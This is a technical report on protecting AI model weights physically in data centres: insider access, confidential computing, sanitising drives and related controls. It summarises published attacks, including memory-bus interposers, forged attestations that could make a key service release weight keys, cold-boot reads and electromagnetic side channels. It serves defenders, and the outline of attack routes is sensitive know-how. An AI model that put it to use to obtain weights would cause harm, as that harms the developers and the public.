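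Builders are a particular problem at AI sites because a company that has waited months for accelerators will want to use one hall while work continues on the next. Many builders work for subcontractors and stay only a few weeks. They see the cable routes and the insides of the walls, and could hide a device before the hall has any alarms. A sensible operator would put a temporary fence around the finished hall, give builders their own gate and inspect each new hall before any servers arrive. The IAEA handbook advises planning security from the start of a design, since protection added later tends to be less cost-effective.

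Vetting is the usual first defence. Microsoft and Equinix check the backgrounds of their security staff, and AWS admits only employees who are US citizens to its US government cloud data centres. Operators can use a background check to find a criminal record, but not to predict who will later accept a bribe. RAND's experts rated bribery among the more promising methods of attack for a crime syndicate, so operators also need to limit what trusted people can do.

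AWS and Microsoft both take access away when people no longer need it. AWS reviews the list of staff who regularly enter each area, and those without a continuing need have to apply as visitors, according to its *Perimeter Layer*. Microsoft reviews its lists every quarter and removes a person's access immediately when they leave or change jobs. It also counts its temporary badges at the beginning and end of every shift. Losing a metal key is more serious than losing a badge, since Microsoft may have to replace anything from one rack lock to all the locks in the facility.

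Visitors to Microsoft's data centres get a badge that opens no doors, and an escort stays with them. If they take the badge home, it expires within 24 hours. Escorts are good at keeping visitors from wandering off, but an escort who doesn't understand the equipment can't easily tell a repair from sabotage, so a cooling engineer's escort should ideally know something about cooling.

Under the two-person rule, even trusted staff may not be alone with a protected asset or carry out a critical action alone. The IAEA handbook recommends the rule for the inner areas of nuclear sites, to deter and detect theft or sabotage. It works only if the second person pays attention. If one technician in 200 would take a bribe and the operator paired technicians at random, only one pair in 40,000 would consist of two corrupt people. But corrupt employees may recruit their friends or arrange to work together,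 so the operator should choose the pairs and change them often.

Bans on personal devices make it harder to photograph equipment or copy data. Microsoft enforces its ban with metal screening, which would also catch most drives. But technicians need laptops and test equipment, and an approved laptop can also be used to carry data out. An operator could reduce this risk by supplying tools that never leave the building.

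Google also tries to protect the machines from people who are allowed near them. It removes or disables exposed ports and monitors storage devices for tampering. Some racks have locked enclosures with their own alarms. When two warning signs occur together, such as an alarm from the rack door and a signal that someone has opened a server, the system can delete the sensitive data on the affected machines and cut the rack off from the network.

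Software that deletes data when sensors detect an intruder can respond in seconds, while guards take minutes. Google claims that even an attacker who reaches a machine can't extract any data, but this is true only if the sensors work and the deletion finishes before the attacker gets to the data. Deletion also doesn't stop anyone from stealing the hardware.

Such a system would be harder to run on a training cluster, where technicians open servers every day and a false alarm could halt the whole run. The operator could set the system to ignore alarms that match a repair ticket, but it then couldn't distinguish a dishonest technician with a genuine ticket from an honest one.

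### When someone else owns the building

A developer that rents space in a colocation building also has to trust the landlord's staff. Even Google, which designs and builds its own data centres, keeps some servers in buildings owned by other companies, according to its security documentation.

According to Equinix's *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments*, a customer's private cage comes standard with one camera inside, pointing at the door. Customers can order more cameras, including views of specific cabinets, and card-and-PIN locks for the cabinets. Equinix's two-person rule, also a custom order, requires two people to present their credentials within a set time before the door opens. This shows that two people were at the door, but the customer still needs cameras or exit readers to know whether both stayed.

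A customer can replace Equinix's access system with its own, but Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency. This is reasonable, since a fire in one cage threatens every other tenant. But a tenant with sensitive model weights would want an alarm on every entry, a record of who came in and why, and racks that stay locked even when the cage is open.

Customers are responsible for some of the weak points, including the security of their administrators' online accounts. Each customer has an administrator who decides who may enter without an escort. The administrator can also let people bring guests without booking a visit, or remove equipment without the usual ticket. These permissions save time for a company that moves a lot of hardware. But anyone who takes over the administrator's account could give an accomplice permission to carry out a server, and the guard at the door would see a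 valid authorization.

### Comparing door logs with system logs

Door records are more useful when the operator compares them with computer records. If someone logs in at a data-hall terminal but no badge record shows them entering the hall, they may have followed a colleague in, or someone else may be using their password. If someone opens a server without a repair ticket, a supervisor can ask why. AWS combines its physical and computer monitoring "on an as-needed basis", which suggests it doesn't compare everything all the time.

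The US Justice Department's first indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, describes in unusual detail how Google monitored access. According to the indictment, Google collected badge times and locations, the internet addresses from which employees logged in, and records of two-factor authentication. Automated tools and human analysts regularly checked this data. The system could alert the security team if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another.

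Prosecutors say Ding asked a colleague to "periodically scan" his badge at the building where he worked, so that he seemed to be there while he was in China, according to NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets*. This would fool anyone who checked only the door records. Comparing them with the login records could have exposed the deception, but only if he connected to Google's network while he was away.

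The Justice Department says Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and May 2023. According to the department's announcement of his arrest, the files concerned the building blocks of the data centres in which Google trains and runs large AI models. NTD reports that Google became alarmed only after he allegedly uploaded more files in December 2023. An eye scanner at the office door would have stopped a colleague from signing in for him, but he could still have uploaded the files, because the alleged theft did not involve the badge.

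## What can someone learn from a running machine by touching it or listening to it?

A server has to decrypt a model's weights before it can use them. Cryptographers have ways to compute on encrypted numbers, but these are far too slow for a large model. The decrypted weights therefore pass through the server's ordinary memory and sit in the accelerators' HBM while the model runs. Someone who can open the machine or put a sensor near it could try to read them there. This is much harder than taking a drive, but it may be the attacker's best option if the operator has encrypted the drives well.

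### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing protects data while a machine is using it, even from the machine's operator. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor. Cloud customers have the most obvious use for it, because they run their work on other companies' machines. A developer with its own data center can also use it to limit what administrators, or intruders who have taken over their accounts, can read.

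NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how the H100's version operates. NVIDIA has published few details, so they had to intercept messages between the software and the chip and compare them with the company's patents. In outline:

1. The server's processor sets up a confidential virtual machine, a software computer that is sealed off from everything else on the server. It encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the server's own operating system never gets. Intel calls its version of the technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.
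2. The GPU starts up and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. A secret key, burned into the chip at the factory, lets the GPU sign an attestation of its identity and software.
3. The virtual machine checks the attestation and agrees on a set of temporary keys with the GPU.
4. The virtual machine encrypts the weights with these keys and puts them in an unprotected staging area. The GPU fetches them over PCIe, the link that connects it to the processor. Anyone spying on the link sees only scrambled data.
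5. The GPU decrypts the weights into a protected part of its HBM. Hardware firewalls prevent the processor and other devices from reading that part.

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links that NVIDIA calls NVLink. On the Blackwell generation, confidential computing encrypts this traffic too, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a newer method that encrypts the PCIe link directly, without the staging area, but the processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. In Vera Rubin racks, encryption covers data travelling between GPUs and processors across the whole rack, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

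Attestation makes all of this useful to someone who can't see the machine. The key management service described earlier can withhold the key to the weights until a server proves that it is genuine and has its protections switched on. This doesn't prove that the server's software is free of bugs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that attestation accurately reports which program is running even if that program has a back door, so the person checking has to know which programs to trust.

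### The HBM is not encrypted

| Where the weights are | Encrypted under confidential computing? | What an attacker with physical access would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The server's ordinary memory | Yes, but with a weakness described below | Put a device between a memory module and its slot |
| PCIe link to the GPU | Yes | Steal the temporary keys |
| HBM | No | Open the chip package and probe it without destroying it |
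| NVLink between GPUs | Yes, on Blackwell and newer | Steal the temporary keys |

Data in the HBM is probably unencrypted while the GPU works, though sources disagree. Gu and colleagues studied the security design and found that code and data must be in readable form in the GPU's memory during processing. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there, but they measured only speed and took the security for granted. NVIDIA's release notes for a different Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, mention encrypted traffic between the GPU and its memory, but that card uses separate memory chips on the circuit board, where an attacker could reach the wires.

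Firewalls protect HBM from software attacks, and its packaging makes physical probing difficult. The memory sits beside the processor chip in one sealed package, under several layers of material, and the connections between the two are tiny and densely packed. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe it would carry a high risk of permanently damaging the silicon. They also note that NVIDIA's design isn't meant to resist such attacks. The risk of damage might not deter a state that could practise on a hundred other chips first. RAND's experts gave the most capable states roughly even odds of defeating tamper-resistant hardware.

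The encryption on the link also has gaps. According to the slides for the talk on *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the H100 system encrypts the content of commands to the GPU but not the data that describe how the commands are queued. A spy could use the unencrypted data to learn something about what the machine is doing, but not to get the weights.

### What it costs in speed

If confidential computing made models much slower, few developers would use it. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, with the protection on and off.

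| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running a large model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Running a model with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the slowdown comes from communication, while the calculations themselves run as fast as before. An instruction from the processor telling the GPU to start a piece of work takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5, because it travels through an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 such instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. Asad and Grunseid cut the slowdown to 4 per cent by bundling all the instructions into one.

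Encryption slows training more because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and better settings can't remove the overhead of encrypting that traffic. Losing 10 to 13 per cent of throughput would lengthen a 90-day training run to between 100 and 103 days. That is a serious delay for a company racing its competitors, but losing the model would do it much more harm.

NVIDIA claims that protected GPUs reach up to 98 per cent of normal speed when running models, which fits these results. Both sources have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, since NVIDIA sells the GPUs and Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. The test also used only one server, while a frontier training run connects thousands, so it doesn't show how much encrypting the traffic between servers would slow training.

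### Three attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, two academic groups published three attacks on the encrypted memory of the server's processor. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and has access to everything that passes between them.

| Attack | Who did it | Cost of equipment | What it works on | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
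| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Under $1,000 | Intel's 3rd-generation Xeon with older DDR4 memory | Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm van Schaik LLC | Under $1,000 | Intel's 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC, with current DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

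In the WireTap attack, researchers passively recorded the encrypted traffic and used it to work out the key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestations for SGX, a technology that protects single programs rather than whole virtual machines. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they built the interposer from second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that getting the key took less than 45 minutes.

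Battering RAM interferes with the signals so that a memory address the attacker is allowed to use points to memory the processor is supposed to protect. On Intel machines, this let the researchers read and change protected data at will, as Intel acknowledges. KU Leuven says an attacker needs only limited access to the server's motherboard, which maintenance staff have, and could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

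TEE.fail was the most serious of the three for AI, because it works on the newer processors that operators pair with current accelerators. In *Poster*, a summary of their own work, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say that earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but that they spent less than $1,000 and used a soldering iron, tweezers and old laboratory instruments. The attacker must also control the core of the server's operating system. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report that calls it a "three-minute attack", though that presumably excludes the time needed to open the server and fit the board.

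The attack requires both physical access to fit the board and rights over the server's software, which excludes many people. A technician may have only the first, and a hacker abroad may have only the second. A dishonest operator has both, as do a technician and a hacker working together.

### How a stolen key undermines trust in GPUs

None of these teams reported taking weights from a GPU. They took keys, which are more useful than they look.

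Once Chuang and colleagues had an Intel attestation key, they could sign statements claiming that any computer was a protected Intel machine. Software from the Phala Network lets people run programs on protected machines with NVIDIA GPUs. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and the software accepted it. They could then run an AI chat program that had no protection but passed every check.

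They used a genuine attestation from another machine's GPU, so they didn't have to break the GPU itself. According to the press report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's attestations are not tied to a particular virtual machine, so only the processor's own statement links the two. Someone who can forge that statement can pass off another machine's GPU attestation as their own. The report lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 as the GPUs with this form of protection.

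Suppose a developer's key service releases the decryption key for the weights to any server that passes attestation. An attacker could buy one suitable server, extract its attestation key in a private workshop, and use that key to make an unprotected machine pass attestation. If they could also get the developer's system to contact that machine, for example with help from someone at a cloud company, the key service would release the decryption key and the attacker could read the weights. This attack would not require fitting an interposer inside a guarded building.

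### Why the encryption repeats itself

All three attacks exploit the same feature of memory encryption. The processor scrambles each block of data with a secret key and the address where it will store the block:

C = E(K, a, d)

Here C is the scrambled block, E the encryption method, K the secret key, a the address and d the data. Because nothing in the formula changes over time, the processor produces the same scrambled block whenever it writes the same data to the same address, and anyone watching the memory can see that the blocks match.

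If a program repeatedly stores one of 16 possible values at the same address, an observer sees the same 16 scrambled blocks recur. If they can find out which value the program was handling at a few known moments, they can start a dictionary that translates blocks into values, without learning K. Some programs that create digital signatures use their secret key in small pieces like this, so an observer could eventually recover the whole key.

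This method doesn't suit model weights. Each scrambled 16-byte block holds eight 2-byte weights. Even if each weight could have only 1,000 values, there would be 10<sup>24</sup> possible blocks, far too many for a dictionary. Battering RAM is different because it can make the processor decrypt data for the attacker.

The obvious remedy is to include in the formula a value that changes with every write. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers did this, but it had to store and check extra information for every piece of memory. Chuang and colleagues say Intel dropped the feature when it increased the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The encryption is built into the chip, and Intel has told them it can't fix existing processors with an update.

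### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published the day the attack became public, Intel says that such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its technology's protections. Intel also declined to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw, for WireTap and Battering RAM. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because such attacks are outside the scope of its protections.

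They have a reasonable case, because these technologies exist mainly to protect customers from malicious software and prying administrators, and data centres have guards. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that an attacker who can't reach the machine can't fit an interposer, so a tightly guarded building is an indirect but effective defence.

But under this argument, as Asad and colleagues point out, the customer has to trust the cloud company to guard the building while assuming that it might be hostile as the operator of the software. This makes some sense, since a software attack can reach thousands of servers at once and a physical attack reaches only the ones somebody has opened. It is less reassuring to a developer who mainly worries about a bribed technician at the cloud company.

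Such an attack would also be unusually easy to hide in a training cluster, because technicians open servers there every day and fitting an interposer would look much like replacing a faulty memory module. An operator could have a second technician watch the work, photograph the inside of each server before closing it, and check every module against the repair ticket. These measures would not catch a device added before the server was delivered.

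Some physical attacks are in scope. The threat model for NVIDIA's GPUs covers someone spying on the PCIe link, according to Gu and colleagues. AMD's newer firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts, in response to an earlier attack, BadRAM. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), an announcement of a talk on Battering RAM, says that this newer attack defeats such defences by creating the duplicates while the machine is running. Intel says that an optional memory-integrity mode on its latest processors can provide extra protection against this technique, but it doesn't claim the same for attacks that only involve listening.

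### Tying a machine to its owner

Since the chips can't be repaired soon, engineers have started looking for ways to prove who has the machine. Ordinary attestation shows that a processor is genuine, but not where it is or who has it.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is one solution. Every processor has a unique number, which appears in its attestation or in the maker's certificates. The organisation that owns the server signs this number with its own key to certify that the machine belongs to it. Before sending data to the server, a user checks the attestation as usual and then compares the processor's number with the one on the owner's certificate. A forged attestation made with a stolen key still identifies the processor the key was stolen from, so the check fails if the owner hasn't certified that processor.

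In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD can issue special signing keys to cloud companies, but each works only with its maker's processors. Another proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance, uses a separate security chip in the server. That takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds another component that an attacker might break. Sakurai works for Acompany, which publishes TEE Anchor, so the comparison is not neutral.

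A developer that owns its training cluster could easily use such a scheme, because it already has an inventory of its processors. It would have to remove machines from the list as soon as it sold or scrapped them. The check would stop an attacker with a compromised server at home from posing as part of the cluster.

It would not stop someone who attacks a machine on the list. Sakurai explicitly leaves this case to the organisation's own physical security. These repairs are still worth having, but they make the locks and the technicians more important, because a server on the list is now assumed to be safe.

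### Memory that outlasts the power

Cutting the power doesn't erase memory immediately. Ordinary memory chips and HBM both store each bit as a small electric charge that slowly leaks away. The machine renews the charge many times a second, but most bits would last much longer than that without being renewed.

*Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) showed that a thief can read a computer's memory after cutting the power. At room temperature, the memory in the test computers kept its contents for seconds, and in some cases longer. When the researchers cooled the chips to about −50 °C, fewer than 1 per cent of the bits had faded after ten minutes. In what became known as a cold-boot attack, they could move a cold module to another computer, read it and recover the keys to encrypted drives. Encrypted memory largely defeats this attack on current servers, because the thief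 recovers only scrambled data and the key is lost when the power is cut.

The same approach is harder against an accelerator, even though HBM has no such encryption, because the thief can't unplug HBM and move it to another machine. They would have to restart the same accelerator within seconds and read its memory before the firmware or other software overwrote it, or open the package while it was still cold. Accelerators also run hot, which makes the charge leak faster.

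No one appears to have published a demonstration of recovering a model from HBM after cutting the power. The physics doesn't rule it out, and a model might tolerate a few wrong bits better than an encryption key would. An operator can reduce the risk with little effort by overwriting the HBM before a planned shutdown, but this doesn't help when a thief cuts the power.

### What chips give away without being touched

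Every electronic device gives off signals that depend on what it is doing. When a chip changes a bit from 0 to 1, a tiny current flows, which creates a magnetic field and a slight change in the power supply. These signals are called emanations, and TEMPEST is the government name for protection against them.

An attacker can recover a model's weights from the physical signals a chip gives off as it runs. They record the signal while the chip multiplies a weight by a series of known inputs. For each possible value of the weight, they calculate the signal it would produce, then keep the value that best fits the recordings. A single recording is far too noisy, so they need many.

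*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to recover the structure and weights of small neural networks on two kinds of microcontroller, the simple chips found in household appliances. *BarraCUDA* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the GPUs in NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and cameras. The researchers held a probe close to the chip and extracted weights from image-recognition networks. Such networks typically have millions of weights, whereas a frontier model may have a trillion.

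Other studies recovered the design of a network but not its weights. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, put a probe over Google's Edge TPU and identified the type and settings of each layer with 99.91 per cent accuracy. The Edge TPU is a small chip for devices and has little in common with the TPUs in Google's data centres. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor next to a graphics card's power cable and worked out the sequence and sizes of the layers without opening the chip package.

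*Graphics Peeping Unit* (Zhan et al., 2022) reports the longest range, though its attack wasn't aimed at AI. The attack picked up signals from NVIDIA and AMD graphics cards up to six metres away, including through a wall. The signals revealed which website a user was visiting and when the user pressed a key.

| Study | Device | Position of the sensor | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Microcontrollers | At the chip | Structure and weights of small networks |
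| Horváth and colleagues | NVIDIA Jetson boards | At the chip | Weights of image-recognition networks |
| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | At the chip | Structure, but no weights |
| Maia and colleagues | Desktop graphics cards | At the power cable | Structure, but no weights |
| Zhan and colleagues | Desktop graphics cards | Up to about six metres away | Websites and timing of keystrokes, but no model |

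Sensors revealed less the further away they were. The attacks that recovered weights all needed a probe within a few millimetres or centimetres of a small chip that the researchers controlled.

### Would this work on a frontier model?

Stealing a whole frontier model this way looks unrealistic. The 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples contains 16 trillion bits. If a sensor could extract one correct bit per second, the theft would take about 500,000 years. At 1,000 bits per second, it would still take 500 years. The attacker could use more sensors, but would have to fit them to many accelerators, under the metal plates that carry the cooling liquid, without anyone noticing.

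Data-centre accelerators make the attack harder still because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and the signals blend together. A rack holds 72 GPUs, and a sensor near one also picks up the others. If the noise from the other 71 were 71 times the target's signal, the attacker would need roughly 71 times as many recordings as if the noise and signal were equal. During training, the weights also change at every step, so the attacker can't record the same calculation repeatedly.

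Keys are a better target because they are short. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key takes a little over four minutes to extract. In *PLATYPUS*, Lipp, Kogler and colleagues (2021) extracted secret keys from Intel's SGX without a probe, by reading the processor's own energy meter. Intel has since restricted access to the meter. An attacker who got a key this way would still need the encrypted weights, but might be able to take those on a drive.

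Developers also keep the structure of their models secret, and a competitor might use a sensor to learn how many layers a new model has or how the work is divided among the GPUs. Even measurements at the building's power cable may reveal when a training run starts, pauses or fails, because thousands of accelerators change their power consumption together.

In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPU restricts its precise timers and switches off detailed performance measurements so that software can't use them as sensors. Asad and Grunseid found that their own measuring tools stopped working in this mode, but the restrictions don't affect a physical probe.

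These estimates rely on published research, but intelligence agencies have studied emanations in secret for decades and may well have better sensors than universities. RAND's experts gave the most capable states roughly even odds of making progress with side channels. Such a state would still have to deal with the size of the model, so it would probably aim for keys or designs, or bribe someone instead.

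### How shielding works

A shield is a closed metal box around a machine, a rack or a whole room. A radio wave that hits the metal sets electrons in motion, and these reflect most of the wave. The rest fades as it travels through the metal.

Engineers measure the effect in decibels (dB):

attenuation in dB = 10 × log<sub>10</sub>(signal power without the shield ÷ signal power with it)

Every 10 dB of shielding divides a signal's power by ten, so a 20 dB shield reduces it to a hundredth, 60 dB to a millionth and 100 dB to one ten-billionth. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a 100 dB shield has the same effect as moving the listener 100,000 times further away. A listener ten metres from a shielded machine would receive a signal as weak as one from an unshielded machine a thousand kilometres away.

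Suppose a server gives off a milliwatt at a frequency of 1 gigahertz. A simple antenna ten metres away would catch about six billionths of a watt, which is more than a million times the natural noise in a receiver with a one-megahertz bandwidth. A 100 dB shield would make the signal about 7,000 times weaker than the noise. A listener can sometimes recover a repeating signal from noise, but at that level they would need a great many repetitions.

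The thickness of metal needed to block a signal depends on the signal's frequency. At 1 gigahertz, a wave loses most of its strength within a few thousandths of a millimetre of copper, so even foil blocks it. At the 50 or 60 hertz of the power grid, the same loss takes almost a centimetre of copper. Low-frequency magnetic signals, such as some of those around a power cable, are harder to contain, so builders use steel or special magnetic alloys to shield against them.

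The weak points of a shielded room are usually its gaps and doors rather than its walls. A gap about half a wavelength long, which is 15 centimetres at 1 gigahertz, works as an antenna, so a door that doesn't close tightly along one edge can undo most of the protection. Shielded doors have rows of metal springs around the frame, which wear out and collect dirt, so the operator has to test them regularly. The room has almost no protection while the door is open for technicians to carry equipment through.

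Cables can carry signals through the wall, so the operator has to fit the power lines with filters that let in the grid's low-frequency current but keep higher-frequency signals from getting out. Data can travel through glass fibre, which doesn't conduct electricity. Air enters through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes. Radio waves much longer than a tube's width fade quickly inside it, and a tube a little over three times as long as it is wide weakens them by about 100 dB.

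An AI training cluster is hard to put in a shielded enclosure because it needs enormous power lines, each with a filter, and thick pipes for the cooling liquid. The lowest frequency that can travel along a pipe is about nine times lower when the pipe is full of water than when it is full of air, although the water also absorbs part of the signal. Using metal pipes bonded to the enclosure wall on all sides reduces the problem. Designers can shield individual racks or the whole hall, a choice that mainly concerns facilities that expect a state to target them.

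## What must happen to drives and accelerators when they leave service?

Every drive eventually leaves the data centre, because it has failed or because the operator is replacing its server. If nobody has erased the drive properly, a stranger may be able to buy the data online without going near the building. Sanitisation means making the data on a storage device unrecoverable before reusing or discarding the device.

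### Why deleting a file is not enough

When someone deletes a file, the computer normally removes it from an index and marks its space as free. The data stay on the drive until something overwrites them. Cloud storage works similarly. Tenable's *Decommission Data and Media Securely*, which draws on an AWS white paper, notes that AWS marks the storage blocks as unallocated after a deletion. Microsoft once warned Azure customers that they could fill a whole virtual disk with zeros and still leave their old data on the physical disk, because the system wrote each new version in a different place.

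On an ordinary magnetic disk, overwriting works well because the new data usually go exactly where the old data were. Some organisations used to overwrite disks up to 39 times. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection.

Flash drives are harder to overwrite. A flash cell can't take new data until the drive has erased the whole block of cells around it, and each erasure wears the block slightly. The drive's controller therefore writes the new version of a file to a fresh block and leaves the old version to be erased later. It also spreads writes evenly across all the blocks so that none wears out early, a technique called wear levelling.

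The drive also has spare blocks that the computer can't address. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of flash, of which the user can reach only 900. Old data may remain in the other 124 gigabytes. On a 122-terabyte drive, 5 per cent spare space could hold three copies of the 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples.

Drives have built-in commands that are supposed to erase every block, including the spare ones, but the owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly. *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) tested this by taking drives apart and reading the chips directly. Of the seven drives whose erase command could be checked, only four carried it out reliably. One reported success but left all its data intact. Those drives are long obsolete, but a buyer still can't easily check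 a new one. According to SNIA (2024), a storage industry association, the IEEE group responsible for the sanitisation standard was still only exploring a certification programme that year.

### Clear, purge and destroy

Chandramouli and Hibbard's guide is the second revision of NIST SP 800-88, the usual reference for sanitisation. NIST published the final version in September 2025, after a draft in July. The guide defines three grades of sanitisation, based on how hard it would be for an attacker to recover the data.

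| Grade | What it should withstand | Typical techniques | Can someone reuse the drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Someone who plugs the drive in and uses ordinary recovery software | One overwrite of all the space the user can reach; a factory reset | Yes |
| Purge | A state-of-the-art laboratory | The drive's own sanitise commands; cryptographic erase | Usually |
| Destroy | A state-of-the-art laboratory | Melting, incineration, disintegration | No |

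The laboratory techniques are difficult but real. *IEEE Std 2883* (Hatfield, 2022) lists replacing a disk's circuit board, reading the raw signal from a bare platter, and electron microscopy. A developer worried about state attackers would therefore have little use for clearing. According to Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, an article for the erasure-software company Blancco, the final NIST text recommends purging over clearing whenever possible. It also recommends destroying highly sensitive drives that leave the organisation, but allows purging if they stay inside.

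The 2014 version of NIST's guidance gave instructions for each type of device. The new version mostly refers readers to IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard that gives the techniques for each kind of drive and connection. Hatfield, who works for the drive maker Seagate, chaired and edited it. IEEE 2883.1, a companion guide to choosing among the techniques, followed in June 2025, according to mystandards.biz's *IEEE 2883.1-2025* (2025).

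IEEE 2883 calls shredding obsolete, and NIST advises against it for anything but the least sensitive data, because storage is now so dense that small fragments can hold a lot. Modern flash chips store roughly 20 gigabits per square millimetre. A fragment 2 millimetres square, about the size the US National Security Agency asks for, could therefore hold 10 gigabytes, or 5 billion weights at 2 bytes each. That is half a per cent of a trillion-parameter model. Nobody appears to have shown that they can read a broken piece of a modern flash chip. A few billion random weights would not make a working model, but the same fragment could hold a great deal of source code.

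Degaussing, which scrambles a magnetic disk with a strong magnetic field, has also become less reliable. It does not work on flash, and some new magnetic disks need a stronger field than existing machines produce. Connolly quotes the final text as saying that degaussing "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique".

### How cryptographic erase works

Overwriting a 122-terabyte flash drive at 3 gigabytes per second takes more than 11 hours. A 30-terabyte magnetic disk at 250 megabytes per second takes about 33 hours. Cryptographic erase takes less than a second because it destroys only the key. On a drive with built-in encryption, it works like this:

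1. The drive generates a random media key before it stores any data.
2. It encrypts everything it writes with this key. If the operator sets a password, the drive also wraps the media key in a second key.
3. At the end of the drive's service, the operator sends the erase command.
4. The drive overwrites the media key, or the key that wraps it, and normally generates a new one.
5. The operator checks that the command finished without errors and records the result.

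The encrypted data are still on the drive, but nobody can decrypt them. The same is true of data in the spare blocks, because the drive encrypted those too.

Cryptographic erase is trustworthy only if the drive encrypted all the sensitive data from the start. If someone switched encryption on later, readable copies may remain in old blocks, so Chandramouli and Hibbard say not to rely on the method in that case. The encryption must have a strength of at least 128 bits, and the key must be random enough to match. The operator must also destroy every copy of the key, including any in a backup.

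Even then, the drive may handle its keys badly. Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University examined several popular consumer drives in 2018 and found that they could bypass the encryption on many of them. One Samsung model stored its key information in flash that used wear levelling, so an old copy of the key could survive after the drive had written a new one. A bad block can cause the same problem. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft includes a sample manufacturer's statement for an imaginary drive. When that drive finds a defect where a key is stored, it tries to rewrite that location and then reports success. Operators should ask how their own drives handle such defects.

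According to Connolly, the final guide also warns that future computers, including quantum computers, could make the method insufficient for data that must stay secret for a long time. This matters less for weights than for medical records, because a ten-year-old model will probably be of little use.

### When a drive does not respond

A broken drive may not respond to an erase command, but its data may still be intact, because a fault in the circuit board can make a drive unusable without damaging the disk or chips that store the data. A facility with 50,000 drives and an annual failure rate of 1 per cent would have 500 failed drives a year, or about ten a week. Some will still accept the erase command, but the operator needs a procedure for those that don't.

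Encryption can also protect the data on a failed drive if the key is stored elsewhere, because the operator can make the drive unreadable by destroying the key in its key management service. But the key has to be specific to that drive. If one data key protects a model spread over hundreds of drives, destroying it would also make every working copy that uses it unreadable. Operators therefore need another layer of encryption with a separate key for each drive.

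The standards give only limited support for cryptographic erase when the key is held outside the drive. According to Hatfield, IEEE 2883 covers cryptographic erase only if the key exists solely on the drive. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), NIST's notice announcing the final guide, mentions new advice on when externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable".

A careful operator would handle one of the 500 drives roughly as follows. Monitoring software detects the fault, the storage system rebuilds the missing data on other drives, and a repair ticket lists the failed drive's serial number and position. A technician removes the drive while a colleague watches, and they scan its bar code to check that it matches the ticket. They then connect the drive to a test machine and try the erase command. If the command fails, they put the drive in a locked container in a room with cameras.

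The operator can destroy drives on site, which avoids the risk of losing them in transit but requires machinery in every building. Otherwise, a specialist collects the drives in a sealed container and transports them in a locked vehicle, and someone counts them before and after the trip. Shredding alone would not meet the new standards for sensitive data, so a developer that can't destroy the encryption key should have the fragments melted or incinerated.

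The last step is to complete a certificate. Chandramouli and Hibbard say it should record, among other things, the drive's manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool, how someone checked the result, and the destination if known. The people responsible for the checks have to sign it and give their names, positions and contact details, along with the date and place.

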